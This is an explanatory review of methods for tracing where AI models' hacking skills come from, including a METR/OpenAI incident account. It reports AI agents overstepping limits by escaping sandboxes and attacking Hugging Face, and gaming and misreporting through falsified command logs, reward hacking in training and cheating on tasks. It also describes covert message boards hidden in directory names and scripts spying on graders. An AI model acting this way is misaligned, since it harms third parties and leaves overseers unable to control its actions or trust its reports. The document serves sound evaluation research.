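The difference comes from fragments of a subject in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases in a few of the English documents it was trained on. Models probably pick up security knowledge in much the same way, from code comments, bug reports and notes on software updates. An experimenter who deletes only documents labelled as security material would leave those fragments in place and underestimate how much the model learns from security material. A filter broad enough to catch every fragment might also remove a lot of ordinary programming, and the experiment would then overestimate how much security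 material contributed.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and fails on general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking seems to draw on both specific facts and general skill. Details of how to get past a particular defence may appear in only a few hundred documents, which a filter could remove. General programming skill is harder to filter out because a model can learn it from almost any large collection of software. I expect filtering to reduce a model's ability to develop exploits more than its ability to reproduce known flaws, but nobody has shown this.

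### The gap for hacking

No published study appears to trace a hacking skill to training data by attribution, or to remove security material from pretraining and measure how much of the skill is lost. A few studies come close. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* varied the number of recorded sessions, but it compared larger and smaller amounts of the same mixture, so its results don't show which kinds of session mattered. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to detect flaws perform very differently depending on the composition of their training data, but detecting a flaw is a much smaller task than exploiting one. When a developer says that it avoided cyber training for a new release, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5, outsiders can't treat the release as a deletion experiment, because the company will have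 changed many other things as well.

The arithmetic experiments are a poor guide to which data produces hacking skill. Their models had at most 152 million weights and learned one narrow kind of calculation from data the researchers had written. Nothing in them suggests that code or practice on components would matter as much in a frontier model. The lessons about method should carry over better, because errors that build up over 30,000 updates are unlikely to vanish in a longer run, and the format of a hacking test can mislead an experimenter just as the layout of the sums did. It is unknown whether 100-step stretches would also give reliable scores for a very large model.

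The methods in this section assume a fixed set of training examples, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on its own attempts at tasks. If a developer deletes one group of hacking tasks, the model learns different habits early on and makes different attempts at the remaining tasks. Those changes are part of the deletion's effect, but a formula that follows only the original run leaves them out. To measure the full effect, the developer would have to remove the tasks and repeat this stage of training.

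Model size is the main obstacle to a test on pretraining data. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. In the browser-engine test described earlier, only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress in exploiting flaws. A model that an academic group could afford to pretrain twice would probably fail at exploit development with or without security material, so comparing the two versions wouldn't show whether that material mattered.

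A developer could save money by repeating only the end of pretraining, with and without security documents. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, the last 50 billion tokens were a mixture richer in instructional and specialised text. Repeating such a phase from a checkpoint saved just before it would cost about a tenth as much as starting over. The comparison would measure only what the late security documents added, since the model would already have read others earlier in pretraining.

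Outsiders could run a smaller version on fine-tuning data. The 486 CTF-Dojo sessions cover six categories of challenge, such as cryptography and web applications. For each category, a researcher could delete its sessions, delete the same number at random for comparison, and fine-tune three times in each condition, for a total of 36 short runs. If deleting the cryptography sessions hurts cryptography scores more than a random deletion does, and leaves the other scores alone, those sessions taught or brought out a skill specific to cryptography. If every deletion has the same effect, the model probably gained general habits of working with tools.

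Either experiment would be more informative if the researchers also tried to restore the lost ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) attempts this in biology by pretraining models of several sizes on data filtered to different degrees, then measuring how much computing it takes to recover the ability. For a hacking model, quick recovery would suggest that most of the skill was latent even without the deleted documents.

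## Comparing the network's internals before and after training

How quickly a model recovers a deleted skill is only indirect evidence of what remained in its weights. Researchers who have the weights can look more directly by finding internal features that the finished model relies on for a skill, then checking whether the reference checkpoint already had them. If it did, the skill may have been latent. If a feature appeared only during training, training probably added something. None of the studies below applied this method to hacking, and the closest ones examined mathematics.

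### Finding a feature and testing it

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, the layer's activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across many of the numbers at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them:

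activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each direction *d* represents one feature, and *z* is how strongly that feature is active. Most *z* values are zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

Suppose a layer produces just two numbers as the model reads some code. The dictionary contains a "loop" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "missing length check" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (2.6, 0.8), the SAE gives the "loop" feature a strength of 2 and the "missing length check" feature a strength of 1, because 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

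An active feature may have no effect on what the model does. Ablation tests for an effect by removing the feature. Here, subtracting the missing-check feature leaves (2, 0), and if the model then stops finding the flaw, it had been relying on that feature. Steering adds a feature instead. Adding three units of the missing-check feature would change the activations to (4.4, 3.2), and if the model then reported a missing check in sound code, that would show the feature can cause such reports. To study where a skill came from, a researcher can steer the reference checkpoint with features that matter in the finished model and see whether the checkpoint's performance improves.

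### A thin layer over old abilities

An influential early answer was that fine-tuning hardly changes what a model can do. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small networks whose abilities they had either built in or trained. In one experiment, they took a network that could already count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the fine-tuning examples, so the network could answer correctly by counting the old letter and adding the difference. If the difference was 2 and the old letter appeared three times, for example, it could add 2 to get five.

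Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper". They found that it often occupied a very small part of the network. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could bring the original ability back. They saw a similar recovery in language models trained on simple children's stories.

In these experiments, the researchers made sure that their models already had a relevant ability, then fine-tuned them gently on small datasets. The results show what fine-tuning can do under those conditions, but not that a long run of reinforcement learning on security tasks would leave a model's abilities equally unchanged.

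### Following fixed features through reinforcement learning

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked a model's features through reinforcement learning, though on mathematics rather than hacking. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the starting model and its later checkpoints together, then kept its 12,288 features fixed. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint would have numbered their features differently, making comparison difficult. The main starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already been through some post-training, so the results don't show what that earlier stage contributed.

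During a short training run of 600 steps, only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic signs, line breaks, the start of new steps and the symbols that enclose formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

The researchers scored each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy required the correct number in the format that training rewarded, while lenient accuracy accepted the correct number in any format. They also tried adding the strengthened features to the starting model:

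| | Used the required format | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2% | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Starting model with features added | 60.0% | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| Model after short training | 53.3% | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Steering reproduced the effect of training on strict accuracy, but most of that effect came from changes in format. The differences in lenient accuracy were well within the margin of error. According to the paper's summary, steering recovers about 80% of the performance gain, which readers could easily mistake for 80% of a gain in mathematical skill.

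Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test. These scores are consistent with a 120-problem test on which correct answers rose from 36 to 49, so chance could account for part of the increase.

The researchers also identified a small set of features that seemed to support arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered lenient accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, and the model began to mix up numbers and make errors in intermediate steps. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The starting model already had the arithmetic features, since the researchers chose them partly because they were strongly active when it occasionally got a problem right.

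Yet holding these features at a suitable strength in the starting model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote out a solution but faded in the starting model.

Sampling, however, seems to show that the ability existed before training. Over repeated attempts, a related base model solved all 29 problems that training seemed to have taught it. A single sampled attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, and the model had failed these problems only when it always chose the most likely next token.

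These results are compatible if the model could already do the arithmetic and training made it do so more consistently. In that case the solutions were latent, but training added the control that made them reliable. Injecting a feature at a fixed strength can't supply that control, because different steps in a solution need different features. The injection may also have failed because the dictionary lacked some of the features the model needed.

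A simpler test supports the view that much of the skill was latent. Giving a starting model a few worked examples in the prompt raised its score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached after training. On harder competition problems, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. The larger gap on competition problems is a reason not to extend the result to exploit development. The tests that removed features were inconclusive on models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

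### Steering with a trained model's help

If a base model can carry out the steps of a solution but chooses them badly, a trained model might be able to guide it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs, each made up of a base model and a version trained to reason at length before answering.

The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to sort the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then found a direction that pushed the base model towards that kind of step. In the final test, both models were given the same text and predicted the next token. When the predictions differed, the researchers used the trained model's activations to choose a category and steered the base model in that category's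 direction. Otherwise, the base model continued as usual.

They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this hybrid recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

The clearest comparison uses three trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which reached nearly the same accuracy on grade-school problems by different kinds of training:

| How the trained version learned | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap recovered | Gap recovered on harder problems |
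|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| Imitating a stronger model | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% | 14% |

Averaged over all sizes and three problem sets, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for models trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the 11% figure might instead mean their method failed to find the right directions.

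Steering affected only about 5–12% of the tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. The hybrid's success depended on applying the right kind of step, since choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28% in the two pairs tested. But the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have solved the problems alone, because the trained model ran throughout and indicated where the base model was about to diverge and which kind of step to use.

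CTF-Dojo's Qwen3 models learned by imitation, so the contrast between the two kinds of training is another reason to doubt that CTF-Dojo merely elicited a latent hacking skill.

### Present but unusable

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a base model that has a feature for backtracking, or going back to reconsider an earlier step, but doesn't backtrack when that feature is activated. The researchers extracted a direction for backtracking from the base model's activations. Adding it to the reasoning model finetuned from that base model reliably made the reasoning model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. A direction taken from the reasoning model didn't make the base model backtrack either.

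The researchers suggest that the direction may represent a more abstract idea, which the two models use differently. A base model could similarly have a feature that responds to unsafe memory use, perhaps because its pretraining data included many bug reports, but be unable to exploit it. Finding that feature in the base model would show that later training had something to build on, but the ability to exploit the flaw could still be new.

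The change that makes a feature usable may also be small. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a single steering direction and nothing else recovered, at many layers, a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. These directions often kept some of their effect when moved to a closely related model. Because a small or brief change to the weights can improve performance a great deal, the size of the change alone doesn't show how much a model has gained.

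### Features that only look new

An evaluator might hope simply to list the features that the finished model has and the checkpoint lacks. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE built for this comparison. It learns one dictionary for both models but gives every feature two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature's base-model direction has almost no length, the feature appears to be new. The usual score is

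score = ½ × [1 + (length in trained model − length in base) / (larger of the two lengths)]

If the lengths are 2 and 0.1, the score is ½ × (1 + 1.9/2), or 0.975. Researchers treat features that score above 0.9 as belonging only to the trained model, and those that score near 0.5 as shared by both models.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this score can be badly wrong. The original method penalises long directions during training. If a feature is present but weaker in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder may also reconstruct the same concept in the base model from other dictionary entries. In both cases, a feature that the base model already had appears to be new.

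To detect these errors, the researchers took each apparently new feature and calculated the amount of it that best rebuilds each model's activations. They then divided the base model's amount by the trained model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is probably new, while a ratio near one means both models have it equally. They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that most of the 3,176 features the original method had labelled as unique to the chat version were labelled unreliably.

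Keeping a fixed number of the strongest features during training, instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem. This method still found features specific to the chat model, including several related to refusals and one for false information, so chat training had produced some new features, contrary to the strongest version of the thin-layer view.

Dictionaries can also miss features that really are new. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the shared dictionary left more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained. The researchers also built it from activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its solution, so it might miss a feature that appeared only midway through the reasoning. The risk would be greater with hacking, because much of the work is responding to errors during a long session. The dictionary would need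 activations from throughout both successful and failed sessions.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers can sometimes learn what a model was trained on without finding individual features. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler comparison. The researchers ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the openings of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences in activations. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated questions.

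The researchers tested 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. An AI agent that could see the differences between a model's internals before and after training, and had five chances to question the model, identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances.

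For a model with public weights, this method might reveal an undisclosed final stage of security training. It would probably work less well on a frontier model. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the traces became so weak that the agents could only guess at the broad subject. General chat training left little or no trace. Even a clear trace of security training would show that the training took place, but not that it produced the skill.

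### What Anthropic compared in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview compares how the base and post-trained versions tend to behave, not how well they can hack. Anthropic took sessions in which the post-trained model had done something misaligned, cut each one just before the action, and had both versions continue from there. Post-training most increased how often the model cheated on tasks and took more initiative than the user wanted. Deception and destructive actions became somewhat less common. The base model was continuing text written by the post-trained model, so some of its misaligned actions may reflect cues in that text.

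Anthropic had trouble tracing these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, so a rise or fall in its activity didn't explain the change in behaviour. Searching the training data for distinctive phrases and commands was simpler and, for some behaviours, turned up examples that had specifically reinforced very similar actions. The rise in cheating makes it more plausible that training accidentally rewarded some unwanted behaviour, but it isn't evidence of a gain in hacking skill.

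Anthropic ran one of its steering experiments on a session in which an early version of the model was searching for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening the feature made the model continue by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused. An evaluator who steers a checkpoint with a hacking feature could therefore easily mistake refusals for a lack of skill, unless they count refusals separately from failed attempts.

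## Testing whether a solution was worked out during the task

A model's weights stay the same during a task, so comparing checkpoints can't show what the model worked out along the way. An evaluator has to examine what the model could remember or read during the attempt, then run the same weights again under different conditions. The baseline in this section is therefore the finished model before it has read or tried anything in the task.

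### Recall, lookup and derivation

Suppose a model exploits a flaw in a web server. It may have recalled an exploit memorised in training. It may have found one on a website, in the project's own records or in notes another agent left. Or it may have derived the exploit by reading the code, trying things and learning from the errors. The exploit could be identical in each case. Many successes also combine these sources, as when the model recalls a general technique, looks up how one function behaves and derives the rest, so an evaluator should ask where each step that the success depended on came from.

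The usual check for recall compares a model's success on flaws that became public before its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, with its success on flaws that became public later. In an invented example, a model exploits 60% of 200 earlier flaws and 40% of 50 later ones. The 20-point drop could reflect memorisation of the earlier flaws or greater difficulty of the later ones. An older model whose cutoff precedes both groups can serve as a control. If it drops from 35% to 20% on the same flaws, difficulty probably explains about 15 of the 20 points. The remaining 5 points are too few to interpret, because with samples of this size chance alone could shift the first model's drop by about 15 points either way.

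The dates can be misleading because developers often publish a repair before anyone announces the flaw, and post-training may use newer material than pretraining did. A previously unknown flaw gives a cleaner test. When Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, there was no known public answer for it to recall or look up, although it may have learned about similar flaws in other programs.

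An evaluator can also alter a task so that a memorised answer no longer works, for example by repairing the flaw. Some benchmarks contain such controls by accident. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were not solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible because the flaw doesn't permit the attack. A model that passes an impossible task must have obtained the hidden string some other way.

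In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to answer ExploitGym tasks without exploiting anything. While running the benchmark in supposedly separate sandboxes, they began exchanging messages, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how agents worked out the way the benchmark generates its hidden strings, which let them produce the answer to any task. They derived these answers during the task, but the answers were not evidence of the skill that the benchmark measures.

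Blocking internet access should stop a model from looking up answers online, but an evaluator needs to check that the block works. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of cheating in the training runs it reviewed involved finding answers on public websites or in version history, the record of changes to a project. An evaluator therefore also has to remove later changes from that record. During the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents got out through a store of software packages that the company had let them use. Logging every connection would help catch such escapes. If a model does equally well with and without internet access, it probably didn't need to look up the answer online, though it could still have recalled it.

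### What a transcript can show

A transcript records the order of events, which helps to separate copying from independent discovery. METR traced how the agents on the message board came to use personal mailboxes, where other agents could leave them messages. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent, struggling with the number of messages on the board, decided to introduce mailboxes as a new convention. METR believes that the second agent had the idea independently, but the first had announced its mailbox on the board, so an evaluator would need to check whether the second had read that announcement. Later, another agent inspected someone else's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention, so it was clearly copying.

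A model's written reasoning can't show by itself whether the model worked out a solution during the task. The model may recall an exploit and then write out a plausible derivation, or use something it has read without mentioning it. The record of its actions can also be wrong. Of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, at least 96 (about 7%) contained clear evidence that an agent had falsified the record of a command or its output. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account unless OpenAI and METR examined different logs.

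Long transcripts are also hard to check. Many ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on AI agents to read them. The agents made mistakes, which the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

A better test of written reasoning is to change it and see whether the exploit changes too. The evaluator stops a successful attempt partway, replaces a correct finding with a false one, and lets the model continue. If the model still writes an exploit that fits the true finding, without rechecking the code, it probably had the answer already. If the exploit fits the false finding, the model was relying on what it had written.

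### Running the same model again

An evaluator can learn more by repeating the task with something removed. Each version needs several attempts, since a single failure may be due to chance.

| Change to the run | If the model still succeeds | If it now fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy, with no notes from earlier sessions | It can recall or rework the solution from the task alone | The earlier work supplied something it needed |
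| A smaller token budget | It needed little exploration, which fits recall | It needed a long investigation, or time to find the answer elsewhere |
| A simpler scaffold | The extra tools were unnecessary | The scaffold did part of the work, or the model couldn't operate without it |
| A fresh copy given only the key finding | Making that finding was the main difficulty | Other parts of the original session mattered too |

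In the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A longer session may help because the model builds on what it learns, or just because it gets more chances to stumble on a solution. To tell which, the evaluator can compare one long session with several short ones that use the same total number of tokens. If a fresh copy succeeds in 8% of sessions with 10 million tokens, ten such sessions would produce at least one success about 57% of the time. If one session of 100 million tokens also succeeds about 57% of the time, there is no sign that the model gained anything by building on earlier work. If it succeeds 90% of the time, what it learned during the session probably made the difference.

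A larger budget also gives a model more time to find a shortcut. In OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board. If a score rises with the budget, part of the increase may therefore come from answers the model looked up, unless the evaluator has excluded successes that relied on outside help.

Changing the scaffold can affect what a model attempts as well as what it can do. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromised computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's consumer products. The weights were the same, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models lacked the ability.

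The last test in the table, giving a fresh copy only the key finding, shows which part of the task was hard. Suppose fresh copies succeed 2% of the time without help and 65% of the time with the full notes from a successful session. If a single sentence, such as "this length is never checked", raises success to 60%, the hard part was noticing the missing check. If it raises success only to 5%, most of the difficulty was in the work that followed. The evaluator should state the finding without explaining how to use it, since an explanation would give away some of that later work.

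A solution may pass all these tests and still rest on general skills learned in training, such as debugging, because the tests only concern where that particular solution came from. To find out where the general skills came from, the evaluator has to examine an earlier checkpoint.

### How much of the search the replications skipped

Two security companies gave other models part of what Mythos Preview had to find, so their experiments resemble the key-finding test. Both companies sell systems for finding flaws and argued that the system around the model matters more than access to a particular model.

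*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort's April 2026 post for the company AISLE, tested eight small or inexpensive models on a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Mythos Preview had found and exploited. Fort isolated the function that contained the flaw and told the models that it handled data from the network, including the length value that caused the flaw. All eight identified the flaw in a single response without tools, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token.

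Those models didn't have to search the operating system or choose a suspicious function. The post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* says that some were also given hints in their prompts about the kind of flaw to look for, and Fort concedes that his wording probably encouraged the models to report a flaw. He says he wasn't testing whether a model could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

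A follow-up showed how much this matters. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort gave both versions to six models, three times each:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Recognised that the repaired version was safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
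| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The bottom three models reported a flaw every time, in the safe version as well as the dangerous one. They may have understood the original function, since all the models described its flaw correctly in the first test. But a model that always answers "vulnerable" is of little use for searching thousands of functions.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Of the eight models Fort tested on it, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. Fort also prompted models for ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and told them that Mythos Preview had overcome a limit on how much data the attack could deliver at once. None produced Mythos Preview's solution. Several produced alternatives that sounded plausible, but nobody ran them.

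Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that left more of the search to the models. Vidoc gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the name of the file that contained each flaw. The model divided the file into sections, and a separate agent examined each one. In the FreeBSD test, the flaw was in section 30 of 42. The agents could also read other files, and in the Botan test the prompt named a second file for them to check.

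| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, a video-processing program | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | Partial | Partial |

With only three runs, these results are imprecise. A model that succeeds three times out of three could have a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The label "partial" can also obscure an important failure. In the closest attempt on wolfSSL, the model reached the right code and noticed a missing check, but it was the wrong check, so the model misjudged the danger.

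Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have succeeded by recalling Anthropic's examples from training, because it was already available before Anthropic published them. It is harder to rule out that the agents looked up the answers, because Vidoc Security doesn't describe blocking their web access. Vidoc Security also tried only to find the FreeBSD flaw, not to reproduce the exploit.

Naming the file saved the models a great deal of searching, but Mythos Preview also had help with its search. Anthropic's scaffold had the model rank files by how promising they looked, ran many attempts in parallel and used a second review to discard weak findings. Anthropic says that the OpenBSD flaw turned up in a set of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Cost alone would not have ruled out a wide search, since Vidoc's scans cost less than $30 per file, or less than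 $30,000 for 1,000 files.

False alarms are the bigger obstacle. If a project has 10,000 functions, one with a serious flaw, and a model wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the real flaw would be hidden among about 200 false alarms. Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms the agents raised while examining the other 41 sections of the FreeBSD file.

Later tests came closer to an unaided search. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that works through a whole codebase without hand-picked excerpts. It detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests with models as small as the smallest in Fort's experiment. AISLE already knew about that flaw, so its new findings in FreeBSD, which the project's maintainers confirmed, are better evidence that the scanner can search. In *System Over Model, Tested*, Clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both appeared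 to miss the flaw at first. A repeat run found it, but among many false alarms.

These studies make it unlikely that Mythos Preview's training introduced the ability to recognise the FreeBSD flaw when given the right piece of code, since the older Opus 4.6 could do that too. Any new ability is more likely to be in searching widely, discarding false alarms or turning a flaw into a working exploit. The studies only partly tested the first two, and none tested a complete exploit.

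### Agents that passed on what they found

The OpenAI incident shows how hard it is to count discoveries when agents can share them. It began during training on 8 May 2026, when an agent needed files for a task from the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get out through the package store, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from these notes.

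OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July after the agents' activity crashed it, and told METR that this erased the messages. Two days later, agents created a new message board in the clean store. This was an accidental version of the test in which a fresh copy of the model gets no notes, because the agents had lost the old messages but kept whatever training had put into their weights.

The agents' new method was to put messages in directory names instead of writing notes in files. METR's account of the agent that started the main board suggests that it worked this out during its task. It found that it could create directories, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and after about seven hours realised that directory names could carry messages. A different channel had already existed for about five hours, but this agent didn't know about it.

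The general idea probably came partly from training. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that training had overlapped with the first message board. OpenAI also found that its models had occasionally improvised ways of communicating during training and been rewarded for it. The company thinks this made agents more likely to think of using the store as a message board. The agents therefore probably discovered the particular method at inference, but their readiness to look for one came at least partly from training.

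Once the board existed, agents shared discoveries quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents were posting. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal data. A second agent reproduced it and posted the result, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack on Hugging Face soon rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. An evaluator who counted every agent that got data would greatly overestimate how many could have found the method themselves.

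Separate steps in the incident had different origins:

| What agents achieved | Where the method or access came from |
|---|---|
| Made a Hugging Face server disclose internal data | One agent appears to have derived the method |
| Repeated that disclosure | Some agents used a version shared on the board |
| Used other people's Hugging Face accounts | An agent found login credentials that were already exposed online |
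| Gained full control of an OpenAI machine on 19 July | Agents retrieved a public exploit and adapted it |
| Regained administrator access to the package store the same day | Agents found keys and code that earlier agents had left there |

The last case would mislead anyone who looked only at the final session. The agents came from a different internal model and had not taken part in the original break-in. A fresh copy tested in a clean store would not have had those keys or that code, so it would have needed another way in.

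Agents also passed on their work deliberately. The agent that started the main board had little budget left when another agent arrived with the same task and much more time. The first agent sent its findings to the second, which then skipped an inspection the first had already done. To measure how much the handover helped, an evaluator could give one fresh copy of the agent the full file of findings, another only the most important result and a third nothing, with the same budget for each.

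METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, though it acknowledges that this is hard to establish without further experiments. A clearer example involves the scoring program, which an agent couldn't watch because submitting its answer ended its session before the program ran. Some agents therefore left behind scripts that reported to the board when the scoring program ran, and only other agents could use what those scripts revealed. For such results, it makes little sense to ask what one copy of the model could do, because the discovery depended on several copies and a place where they could share information.

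### When a discovery becomes trained in

If a model discovers a solution during a training attempt and earns a reward, the next update to its weights makes the same actions more likely. In that first attempt, the model discovered the solution at inference. If a later checkpoint uses the same method readily, the method may now count as trained in when compared with a checkpoint saved before the reward.

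A rare success can have a strong effect on training. In the group comparison used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about +2.6, compared with +1.7 for each success when two of the eight succeed. OpenAI hasn't published its exact training method, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.

OpenAI gives two examples from its own training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library it could test but not inspect. It found a weakness in the set-up, gained access to the original and copied it. In the other, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. It found that its browser had far more control over the machine than it needed and used that control to change the time. Both agents earned a reward, so training strengthened the behaviour.

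When a model succeeds by reading another agent's note, it learns from its own actions, which include looking for notes and following them. Training may therefore make it more inclined to search for help in general without making it better at deriving the method itself. If an evaluator then removes the notes, the model might search just as persistently and still fail.

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside the task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. These trends are consistent with rewards teaching the behaviour. They could also partly reflect a change in the environment, because notes from earlier agents could accumulate in shared systems as training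 went on and give later agents more to find.

To separate these explanations, OpenAI could give checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the run the same tasks in a clean environment with no notes. If the later checkpoints still probed more often and found ways out more quickly, the change would be in the weights. If the difference disappeared, the accumulated notes would be the better explanation. Giving every checkpoint the same old notes would then show whether training had made the model better at using them.

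METR could not run this kind of test. Its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI had already deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of future incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. To make that possible, developers would have to preserve the earlier checkpoints and a clean copy of the training environment as well as the transcripts.

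## What developers say they trained, and how their models compare

Outsiders usually can't sample, retrain or examine the checkpoints behind a commercial model, but they can compare released models. Developers say they handled cyber training differently in several recent ones. OpenAI says it trained one model directly to find software flaws. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of two models and tried to weaken the hacking ability of a third. If these models differed in no other way, their scores would show what cyber training adds.

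The models differ in many ways besides what their developers say they trained, so comparing them is a natural experiment with poor controls, and is much less rigorous than deleting data and retraining. Each model is compared with another released model, not with an earlier checkpoint of itself.

| Model | What the developer said about training | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's first model "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities" | Passed 12 of 15 simulated attacks; its predecessor passed 8 |
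| Claude Mythos Preview | "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" | Full exploit in 70.8% of Firefox trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" | Full exploit in 1.2% of Firefox trials |
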